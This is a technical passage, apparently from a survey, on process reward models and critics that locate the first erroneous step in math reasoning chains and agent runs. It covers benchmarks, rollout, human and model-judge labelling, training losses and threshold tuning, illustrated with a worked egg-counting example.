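Let Iᵢ and Oᵢ equal 1 if step i passes the incoming and outgoing checks, and 0 if it fails. An ordinary sequential critic stops at the smallest i for which Iᵢ = 0. PRO first raises an alarm at the smallest i for which either Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0, then takes a closer look. The researchers prove that this alarm can't come later than the ordinary critic's stopping point, which follows directly from adding a second condition. The proof doesn't show that the alarm is at the source of an error, or that there is an error at all.

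In the egg chain, the outgoing check probably wouldn't flag s₁, because s₂ continues correctly from it. It might flag s₂, because its 10 eggs can't cover Wednesday's 15. Finding s₁ would then depend on the repairs, but a correct repair can still look inconsistent, because PRO checks the repaired step against its neighbours without rewriting the rest of the chain. For example, if the model corrects s₁ to 20 eggs, the new step conflicts with s₂, which still subtracts 30.

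The table compares PRO with GoV on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, as Wang, Yang and colleagues ran them.

| Critic | Errors located: GoV → PRO | Sound chains accepted: GoV → PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (September 2024) | 68.1% → 68.1% | 94.8% → 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 71.0% → 76.8% | 97.4% → 90.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) | 68.6% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 79.7% → 80.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% |

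The gain with Qwen2.5-72B is 12 more errors located among 207 flawed chains, but there are also 13 more false alarms among 193 sound ones. Its localization F1 rises only from 82.1 to 83.2. The results also depend on the set-up. When Fang and colleagues ran GoV with the same model, it located 67.6% of the errors, 3.4 points less than in the newer study.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested PRO with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-32B. The full method located 68.1% of errors. It located 56.3% without the outgoing check, the closer look and the final comparison of candidates, and 44.9% when only the final comparison was removed. The outgoing check and the closer look therefore made PRO less accurate unless the model then compared possible sources.

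PRO's lead was larger on medical reasoning, where the researchers used 225 sound chains and 225 copies with a planted error. PRO located 27.1% to 42.2% of the errors, depending on the critic, compared with 12.4% to 33.8% for GoV. It again accepted fewer sound chains, for example 71.1% compared with 81.8% when the critic was Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-V3.2 reading whole chains located the most errors, 44.9%, but accepted only a third of the sound chains.

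One medical chain, about a boy with type 1 diabetes, has an unsupported causal claim at step 2. Step 5 then refers to beta cells producing furosemide, a diuretic, instead of insulin. GoV marked step 5 as the first error, while PRO correctly marked step 2. But the furosemide error doesn't obviously follow from the claim at step 2, so it may be a separate mistake rather than a result of the first.

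The researchers also used a task with a controllable number of steps. It starts with N numbers and adds neighbouring pairs until one number remains, which takes N(N − 1)/2 additions. Half the chains contain an addition with one wrong digit. These are the scores with Llama-3.3-70B:

| Starting numbers | Additions | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 15 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
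| 8 | 28 | 46.6 | 56.5 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute PRO's growing lead to errors travelling further in longer chains. That explanation is doubtful, because a critic can spot a wrong addition in this task without looking at any later step. In Fang and colleagues' version of the test, GoV with Qwen2.5-72B still had an F1 of 98.1 with eight starting numbers. PRO may only be letting Llama correct its own mistakes in checking the sums.

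### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its mistakes can be harder to undo than those in a written solution, since it may send an email or delete a file before anyone notices. *AgentProcessBench* contains 1,000 agent runs with 8,509 steps labelled by people. The strongest critic on this benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview (March 2026), scored 81.6% at judging steps but only 65.8% at finding the first error. The second score counts a run without errors as correct if the critic reports none.

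This gap may come from later mistakes that are easier to see, but it could also arise without them. To place the first error at step 3, a critic has to accept the first two steps and reject the third. If it had an independent 81.6% chance of judging each step correctly, it would get all three right only 54% of the time. Longer runs give the critic more chances to make a mistake. On the longest quarter of runs, the critics' step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and their first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7.

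The benchmark instructs critics to judge each step by the information available when the agent took it. A critic can still work backwards, as PRO does, and re-examine an earlier step after finding a later problem, as long as it calls that step wrong only if the agent could have avoided the error with the information it had then. The generator could have avoided the mistake in s₁, because the problem specifies half of what is left. An agent that makes a sensible search and receives a server error has not made a mistake. The prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, similarly favours the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but introduced an error anyway.

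### The first error and the cause of the failure

Studies of agents often look for the step that caused a failure, which isn't always the first wrong step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines that step by what would happen if a mistaken action were replaced with a correct one, with everything before it kept the same and the later steps free to adjust. If the failed run would then succeed, the mistake is a "decisive error". When there are several, the earliest counts as the cause.

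In the egg chain, s₁ is both the first error and the decisive one. But if s₀ had also included the false claim that 20 eggs are two dozen, the first error would be in s₀, and the answer would still be −5 after correcting it. A chain with a correct answer has no decisive error, even if one of its steps is false. Finding the decisive error is more useful for fixing a failed run, but checking a proof requires finding the first error, whether or not it affected the conclusion.

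Testing for a cause by rerunning the chain can also single out a sound step. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a wrong answer as the earliest step that can be replaced so that the generator, rewriting everything after it, reaches the right answer. If sound steps can be replaced too, s₀ may qualify, because the generator gets another chance to read the sentence about Tuesday correctly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by choosing the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the outcome. In the egg chain this would normally be s₁, since restarting at s₂ keeps the wrong 30. Shah also built an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The method divided the blame almost equally, 0.44 to 0.45, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule would assign it all to the earlier step.

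Critic models still have difficulty locating decisive errors. On Zhang and colleagues' 184 failed runs, the best method in May 2025 identified the exact step in 14.2% of them. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the 2026 model GLM-5.2 on the same runs. It scored 17.9% when it read the whole log at once and 52.7% when it first mapped which steps used information from which others. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another agent left out a film at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The map helped the critic identify step 16 as the source of the error.

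Some of this improvement came from choosing better between neighbouring steps. With the simple prompt, GLM-5.2 was one step off in another 28.8% of runs, so the two methods differ much less if answers one step off count as correct (46.7% and 57.1%). Planted errors were much easier to locate, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' study. On a set of runs with planted errors, GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% with the simple prompt and 80.3% with the map.

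Long logs remain hard even for stronger models. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, report that critics tend to settle on a plausible fault before they have read enough. GPT-5.5 located the earliest harmful passage in 6 of 33 research runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3. After three more turns that pushed them to look for new evidence, GPT-5.5 located it in 8 and Opus in 5. On shorter logs, where the critics had already seen most of the evidence, the extra turns often made them abandon a correct answer.

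Some runs may not have a single cause of failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 agent runs. Of the marked steps, 56.1% had only one expert's vote and 16.2% had all three. Some disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts writing code. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may only reflect differences in thoroughness. Still, when a task has several reasonable approaches, a list of suspect steps ranked by agreement, which the paper uses, is a better guide for repair than a single step number.

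## Obtaining step labels to train on

A PRM learns to score steps from examples with step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the choice of label source as a trade-off between fidelity and scale, since people give the most reliable labels and automatic methods give far more. The sources also differ in what they measure, which affects what the PRM learns.

### Labels from people

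Uesato and colleagues collected step labels for grade-school problems in 2022 by having annotators mark the first major mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024), which reused the definition, describes such a mistake as a step that is incorrect or that must be revised before the correct solution can be reached. In the 2022 experiments, supervising steps and supervising final answers led to similar final-answer error rates, though step supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues attributed the similar results to the experiments' small scale. With many more labels and harder problems, their PRM clearly beat an outcome reward model at picking correct solutions.

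The labels for that PRM became PRM800K. OpenAI's labellers judged 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions, all written by a version of GPT-4 (2023). Without quality-control items and unfinished work, this left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Labellers chose between three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moves the solution forward.
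- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standard but makes no progress, such as a restatement of the problem.
- **Negative:** anything else.

A true step can be labeled negative if it skips so much working that a reader can't easily check it. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

At first, labellers compared several possible continuations at every step, but this was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, they read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step, so each flawed solution contributes good steps followed by one bad step. In this phase, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, although only 13.2% of the solutions reached the right answer.

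Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, they showed labellers the wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated most highly, then retrained the PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels were likely to be informative. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM replaced the labellers, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did. Retraining the selecting model between rounds brought no further gain in the simulation.

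Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions to qualify, so some wrong labels probably remain. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one method.

Human labelling takes much longer for harder problems. Steps in PRM800K are quicker to judge than those in the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, which needed 15 minutes each. At that rate, labelling 800,000 steps of advanced proofs to match the size of PRM800K would take 200,000 hours and be very expensive.

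### Labels from rollouts

If a problem has a known answer, a program can label the steps of a solution without human annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this method, Math-Shepherd, in 2024. It cuts a solution after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and compares each final answer with the known one. If c of K completions, called rollouts, reach the known answer, the step's "soft" label is c/K. Its "hard" label is 1 (correct) if at least one rollout reaches the known answer and 0 if none do.

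The public Math-Shepherd dataset has 445,000 chains labelled in this way. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For a 16-step chain with a wrong answer, running eight rollouts after every step except the last requires 120 completions.

OmegaPRM, which Luo, Liu and colleagues also published in 2024, reduces this number with a binary search:

1. The search runs rollouts from the middle of the chain, after step 8 of 16.
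2. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first eight steps as sound and looks for the error in the second half. If all fail, it looks in the first half.
3. It tests the middle of the remaining half and repeats until one step is left.

The result is the first step after which rollouts stop succeeding. A 16-step chain needs four tests, which take 32 completions instead of 120. OmegaPRM combines this method with a tree search that chooses which partial solutions to explore.

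The search assumes that once rollouts fail, they also fail from every later step. It can therefore return the wrong step in the baker's chain, where s₁ takes half of 60 eggs instead of half of the remaining 40. The search first runs rollouts after s₁. If all of them use the 30 eggs, they fail, rollouts from s₀ then succeed, and the search correctly returns s₁. But if even one rollout corrects the number to 20, the search treats s₁ as correct and can only return s₂ or s₃.

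### What eight rollouts measure

A rollout label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is valid. Suppose a correct step on a hard problem leads to the right answer in 10% of rollouts. If we sample eight rollouts, all of them will fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the hard label will then mark the step wrong. Now suppose a step is wrong but the generator recovers from it 10% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts will succeed about 57% of the time, and the hard label will then mark the step right. Rollout labels can't distinguish these two steps because both have the same 10% success rate.

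| Chance that one rollout succeeds | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

More rollouts don't eliminate labeling errors. With 32 rollouts, the correct step on the hard problem and the wrong step both almost always pass. A stricter rule, such as requiring half the rollouts to succeed, would reject more wrong steps but also more correct steps on hard problems.

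Like a critic's false alarms, these mistakes accumulate along a chain. If five correct steps each had a 10% success rate and a 57% chance of passing, all five would pass only about 6% of the time (0.57⁵). The rest of the time, the labels would place the first error too early.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of the opposite mistake. A solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. A model continuing from this step can still reach the right answer if it tests 481 for factors, so rollouts can give the false claim a high score.

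The same study compared hard rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. When seven Qwen2.5 models from 2024 each generated rollouts, the resulting labels matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The match was 63.1% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, and 65.5% for one with 1.5 billion. In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. If the tested part has a similar mix, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than the rollout labels did.

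Agreement was much better in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained a PRM for writing software tests and labeled each step by comparing its success rate with that of the step before. Human reviewers checked 450 of the labels and changed 46 (10.2%). The two studies' figures don't show which labeling rule is better, because the tasks differ and reviewers who start from an existing label may be less likely to disagree with it than people who label from scratch.

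### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

A model judge is a critic that labels training data. It reads the steps, as a human labeller does, and needs no rollouts. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares this source of labels with the others. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (September 2024) on each of four sets of labels. The table shows each PRM's localization F1 on ProcessBench.

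| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

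Human labels gave the best average with the least data. Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, where eight rollouts from a correct step rarely all fail, and fell far behind on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 41.3% of sound chains and located 12.7% of errors. Training on the judge's labels for the same chains raised these figures to 97.1% and 24.7%. This fits the calculation above, because rollout labeling will have marked many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

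The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because only the labels changed. PRM800K also has different solutions, which Lightman and colleagues selected to fool a PRM, so some of its advantage may come from those solutions rather than from human judgement.

PRMs trained on rollout labels are particularly poor at detecting faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. Of the 259 such solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on rollout labels in effect produces a value model, which predicts future success. When they used PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer, however, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored highest (65.9%), above the one trained on human labels (64.9%). Neither beat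 a majority vote (66.2%).

Judges can be unreliable too. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains PRMs for answering questions with a search engine, human reviewers agreed with 84% of the step labels from QwQ-32B (March 2025). In the study's audits, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the audit, and they were judged on whether they added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether they are true.

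### Keeping the labels on which methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (September 2024). They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found none. This "consensus filtering" left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these did about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on the full set with rollout labels.

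Agreement between the two methods is informative because they have different weaknesses. Rollouts use the answer key, which the judge doesn't have, but they can label a wrong step correct if the generator later repairs the mistake. The judge can catch such a step because it examines the step itself. Filtering by agreement can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it may discard more of the hard problems, where the methods are likely to disagree.

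The team also tested how many of the eight rollouts should succeed before a step counts as correct. Results got worse as the threshold rose from one to seven, so they recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. One lucky rollout can easily approve a wrong step, but a higher threshold would mislabel many more correct steps on hard problems as errors. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.1 for a valid step trains the PRM to give it a low score, even though nothing is wrong with it.

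For their released models, the researchers filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. Eight rollouts per step on the original 3 million would require 168 million completions if the solutions averaged seven steps. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (January 2025) scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the PRM trained on PRM800K and 12 more than the judge scored by voting over eight answers. Automatic labels can therefore produce a better PRM than human labels when there are enough of them and a second method removes the doubtful ones.

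### Training with fewer labels

Four studies from 2026 try to reduce the cost of labeling further. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* cleans up rollout labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither step labels nor an answer key. Jia and colleagues learn from whole-solution labels by treating the weakest step as decisive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human step labels with many final-answer labels.

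The table compares their average F1 on ProcessBench with that of a PRM trained on human labels. In the first three rows, that PRM is the Qwen team's model from January 2025. In the last row, it is one that Gan and colleagues trained on the same base model.

| Method | Base model | Human step labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRM trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) | None | 57.4 | 56.5 |
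| Unsupervised PRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024) | None | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Weakest step, final answers only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (2024) | None | 40.2 | 56.5 |
| Reasoning state propagation | Qwen3-4B (2025) | 20% of PRM800K | 65.8 | 56.6 |

**Noise-aware training** first targets rollouts that succeed only because they correct the step being labeled. A small judge model reads each successful rollout and counts it as a failure if it explicitly revises that step. With one 7-billion-parameter generator, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%. The PRM then trains on the corrected labels and scores its own training data. Where its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Three such rounds correct the labels of some sound steps that rollouts had marked wrong.

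Without either correction, the PRM scored 30.4. With both, it slightly exceeded the PRM trained on PRM800K, but only because it did better on easier problems. It led by 77.9 to 68.2 on GSM8K and trailed by 44.1 to 50.7 on OlympiadBench, where it accepted 60.5% of sound chains, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model. Letting a PRM revise its own labels is also risky, because it can reinforce its mistakes. When Gan and colleagues used a PRM's confident predictions as labels for unlabelled steps, its score fell to 2.1. The noise-aware method may avoid this because it starts from rollout labels and changes only those that strongly conflict with the PRM's predictions.

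**The unsupervised PRM** gets its training signal from a language model's own probabilities. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error itself. They then measure how likely the model finds these signs. If pₜ is the probability of a plus after step t, the score for an error at step j is

log(1 − pⱼ) + Σ log pₜ, summed over all t < j.

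Suppose the model gives the four steps of the baker's chain probabilities of a plus label of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The probability that the first error is at s₁ is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.20 for s₃ and about 0.05 for "no error", so the training favours s₁.

The method scores about 13 solutions together, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. As a side effect, the score can become very high when every solution gets the same label, for example "error in the first step", because a repeated pattern is easy to predict. The researchers added a penalty for batches dominated by first-step errors or by "no error".

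With no training, the same language model averages 37.2 when it picks the most likely error location for each solution separately, so the method adds about 11 points. The method accepts only 55% of sound chains on OlympiadBench and 48% on Omni-MATH. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a version on PRM800K's human labels, and the two versions were almost equal at choosing the best of eight solutions (60.1% and 60.0%). That result is weak evidence of how well they locate errors, since the Qwen team's four PRMs also scored within two points of each other on that test while their ProcessBench scores differed by almost 28 points.

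**The weakest-step method** starts from the rule that a chain is flawed if any part of it is flawed. The PRM gives an error probability pₜ for the chain up to each step, and training compares a combination of these with the label for the whole chain. The obvious combination is the largest pₜ. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, which is enough to predict whether the chain is flawed but useless for finding the error. They therefore use a weighted average, Σ wₜpₜ, in which

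wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Steps with a high error probability get more weight, but no step's weight falls to zero. The setting α controls how strongly the weights favor these steps. If four steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the first gets 13% of the weight at α = 1 and 0.6% at α = 0.2.

This method scored 40.2 with only final answers as labels. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same chains scored 27.8, and Jia and colleagues' version of OmegaPRM scored 30.8, so the method uses final answers more effectively and needs no rollouts. However, it located only 11.3% of the errors on Omni-MATH.

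Better whole-chain labels may help. A PRM trained from Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, using only whether each chain contained an error, scored 64.3, close to one trained on the step labels. This saved no human work here, because people had to find the errors to produce the labels. Mislabelled chains also seem to explain only a small part of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3. When Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the sound chains with flawed ones labelled as sound, the score fell only to 62.0. The newer base model and the different solutions probably account for much of the rest.

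**Reasoning state propagation** allows for chains that recover from an error. For each step, the PRM predicts a "break" probability bₜ that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability rₜ that it fixes an earlier one. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ.

In the baker's chain, suppose g is 0.95 after s₀, and s₁ has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.02. Then g falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.19. The predicted error is the first step at which g drops below 0.5, here s₁. Human labels train g at individual steps. Final-answer labels train it at the end of the chain, but they also influence g at earlier steps because each value depends on the one before.

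Most of the gain comes from using both kinds of label. The method scored 58.3 with step labels alone, 56.2 with final-answer labels alone, and 65.8 with both. Removing the repair probability lowered the score by only 1.3 points. The final-answer labels were also cleaner than usual because another reward model helped filter them. Adding more of them improved search and reinforcement learning but barely changed the ProcessBench score.

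The 9-point lead over a PRM trained on human labels should be read alongside the result for Jia and colleagues' step-trained PRM, which scored close to 64 on the same base model. That PRM used far more of PRM800K than Gan and colleagues' standard setup, which uses a fifth of it. Gan and colleagues' method therefore mainly saves human labels, since a fifth of them gives roughly the same score as the larger set. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B still scored higher, at 70.5 in Gan and colleagues' test and 73.5 in the Qwen team's.

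## Training a process reward model and reading the error location from its scores

A standard PRM is an ordinary language model with a different last layer. The last layer normally turns the model's internal state at each point in the text into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace it with a small classifier that turns the same state into a single number between 0 and 1, which they read only at the end of each step. Zheng and colleagues, for example, read it at the second of the two line breaks between steps. The model processes text from left to right, so the score pₜ for step sₜ depends on the problem and on steps s₀ to sₜ, but not on later steps. A single pass over the chain scores every step, and the PRM writes no text.

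During training, a loss function compares each score with the step's label. Let cₜ be 1 if the label says that step t is correct and 0 if it says that the step is wrong. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ [cₜ log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − pₜ)],

summed over the labelled steps. Training changes the model so as to make L smaller. In the baker's chain, s₀ is correct and s₁, which halves 60 eggs instead of 40, is wrong. If the PRM gives these steps 0.96 and 0.62, the loss is −log 0.96 − log 0.38, or about 1.01 with natural logarithms. Lowering the score of s₁ to 0.10 would reduce the loss to about 0.15.

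Steps s₂ and s₃ don't contribute to the loss, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the Qwen PRMs, drop every step after the first one labelled wrong. For soft labels, which are fractions, they replace the cross-entropy with the squared difference between score and label.

### From scores to a location

The user picks a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the first error. If no step does, the PRM has found no error. The scores below are invented for the baker's chain.

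| Step | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀: 40 eggs left after Monday | 0.96 | passes | passes |
| s₁: half is 30 eggs | 0.62 | passes | **first error** |
| s₂: 40 − 30 = 10 | 0.74 | passes | – |
| s₃: 10 − 15 = −5 | 0.08 | **first error** | – |

The PRM finds the true error with a threshold of 0.7, but with 0.5 it finds s₃, the step where the error becomes obvious. Taking the lowest score would also give s₃.

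Raising the threshold can only move the predicted location earlier in the chain or turn "no error" into a location, so correct accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Error accuracy can rise or fall, because a higher threshold may catch a true error that had passed or reject a sound step before the error. At a threshold of 0.97, the predicted location for the baker's chain would be s₀.

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues needed a threshold for two Skywork PRMs that output plain scores. (For the other PRMs, they used the models' own correct-or-incorrect predictions.) They chose the threshold with the highest localization F1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and applied it to all four collections. A PRM may give sound steps lower scores when the mathematics is harder, so a threshold suited to easy problems may reject too many sound steps on harder ones. Skywork-PRM-7B (November 2024)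 accepted 82.9% of the sound chains on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench.

The threshold probably isn't the only cause, because the acceptance rate of RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (2024) also fell from 99.0% to 43.1% without a tuned threshold. The Skywork models' GSM8K scores are also slightly inflated, because the same chains were used for tuning and testing.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also chose both the threshold and the way of reading the scores on the GSM8K chains. One of its methods rejects a step if the change in score from the previous step is below a threshold. In the table above, the score drops by 0.34 at s₁ and by 0.66 at s₃, so this method would still need the right threshold to pick s₁. Gan and colleagues avoid tuning by fixing the threshold at 0.5.

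For Hard2Verify, the test of olympiad proofs, Pandit and colleagues tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 proofs from the test set itself, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. They report that scores can vary considerably with the threshold. A PRM's published F1 therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, and the PRM may do worse on new material without labels for tuning.

A single score also hides how reliable it is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that outputs a second number, κ, which is higher when the score μ is more dependable. It lowers doubtful scores before applying the threshold:

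adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

A step with μ = 0.8 gets an adjusted score of 0.70 if κ is 3 and about 0.78 if κ is 63. With a threshold of 0.75, only the second, more dependable score would pass. The method still needs a threshold, which the study sets by searching for the best F1 on validation data.

### Scores that assume no earlier error

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed conditional reward modelling in September 2025. They argue that most PRMs judge steps in isolation. (A standard PRM does see the earlier steps, but nothing in its loss ties the scores together.) Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that every step before it was right. The probability that the chain is still sound after step t is then

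S(t) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the probability that the first error is at step t is h(t) × S(t − 1).

Suppose the model gives the four steps of the baker's chain h values of 0.05, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The first error is then at s₀ with probability 0.05, at s₁ with 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, at s₂ with about 0.11 and at s₃ with about 0.13. The remaining 0.13 is the probability that there is no error. These probabilities add up to 1, so a user could choose the most probable location without a threshold.

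For chains with a right final answer, training raises S at the last step. For chains with a wrong answer, it lowers S at the last step and raises the probability of the labelled error location. With pₜ = 1 − h(t), the losses for sound chains and for the error location are exactly the cross-entropy above with all steps after the first error removed. The Qwen PRMs drop those steps, so they already learn something close to h(t). The conditional model adds the term that lowers S for wrong answers and a consistent way of combining the scores.

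It also defines an error differently from ProcessBench. It counts a step as wrong when the reasoning can no longer reach the right answer, so a chain that contains a false step but ends in the right answer counts as sound. Its training data is Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues' main experiments measure how well the model helps choose or produce solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about locating errors. In one experiment, a small generator wrote 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (2024) chose one solution per problem. The conditional model chose a correct answer for 56.6% of the problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM and 44.8% for a majority vote. Some of the two-point lead over the ordinary PRM may come from how the solutions were ranked, because the ordinary PRM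 used its lowest step score and the conditional model used S.

The error locations mattered much more. Training the conditional model only on final answers reduced its accuracy to 38.2%, below the majority vote. Using the location labels for 10% of the available data raised it to 47.6%.

### Scoring a step with the whole chain in view

A standard PRM has to score s₁ in the baker's chain before the −5 eggs appear. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. For each step, the model receives the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the rest of the chain. It checks whether the step agrees with what came before, is used reasonably by later steps, is valid in itself and still serves the problem, then gives a verdict. GPRM writes out this analysis, so it isn't a classifier of the kind described above, and it needs no threshold.

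Later steps can also keep a PRM from marking a sound step as an error. A generator may take a step that looks odd and justify it two steps later, and a PRM that scores the step without that justification may reject it.

In the first stage of training, a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, planted errors in solutions and wrote analyses for GPRM to imitate. GPRM then underwent reinforcement learning on difficult examples from PRM800K. Chains in PRM800K stop at the first error, so the teacher had to write continuations, and the researchers kept only those that ended in a wrong answer. This filtering may teach GPRM to treat a wrong answer as a sign of an earlier error, which wouldn't help with flawed chains that end in the right answer.

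The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 on ProcessBench in November 2026, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. The researchers also removed parts of the smaller model's input after the first training stage.

| Input | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 72.3 |
| Without its earlier verdicts | 61.1 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 |
| Without either | 57.0 |

Showing the model the later steps added 16 points. Earlier verdicts helped only when the model could also see the later steps, perhaps because it otherwise carries a wrong verdict forward with nothing to contradict it. In a separate analysis, the model picked the wrong location in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

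The overall score is less impressive than these differences suggest, because the study's ProcessBench comparison leaves out the two strongest PRMs from January 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3, both without seeing later steps or generating any text. GPRM's advantage is that it comes close to the 72B model at a fraction of the size, though its written analyses take more computation per step.

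Looking ahead uses about 10% more tokens when the chain is already finished. During a search, where a generator proposes several candidates for the next step, it uses 72% more, because the generator has to complete each candidate before GPRM can evaluate it.

GPRM may also transfer to agents. The 14-billion-parameter version found the earliest error in 54.0% of a set of failed agent runs, compared with 45.0% for a specialised method using GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt.

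### PRMs compared with prompted critics

The table shows localization F1 on the two main tests. The ProcessBench scores date from December 2024 and January 2025, and the Hard2Verify scores from October 2025.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (2024) | PRM | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (2024) | PRM | 56.5 | – |
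| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
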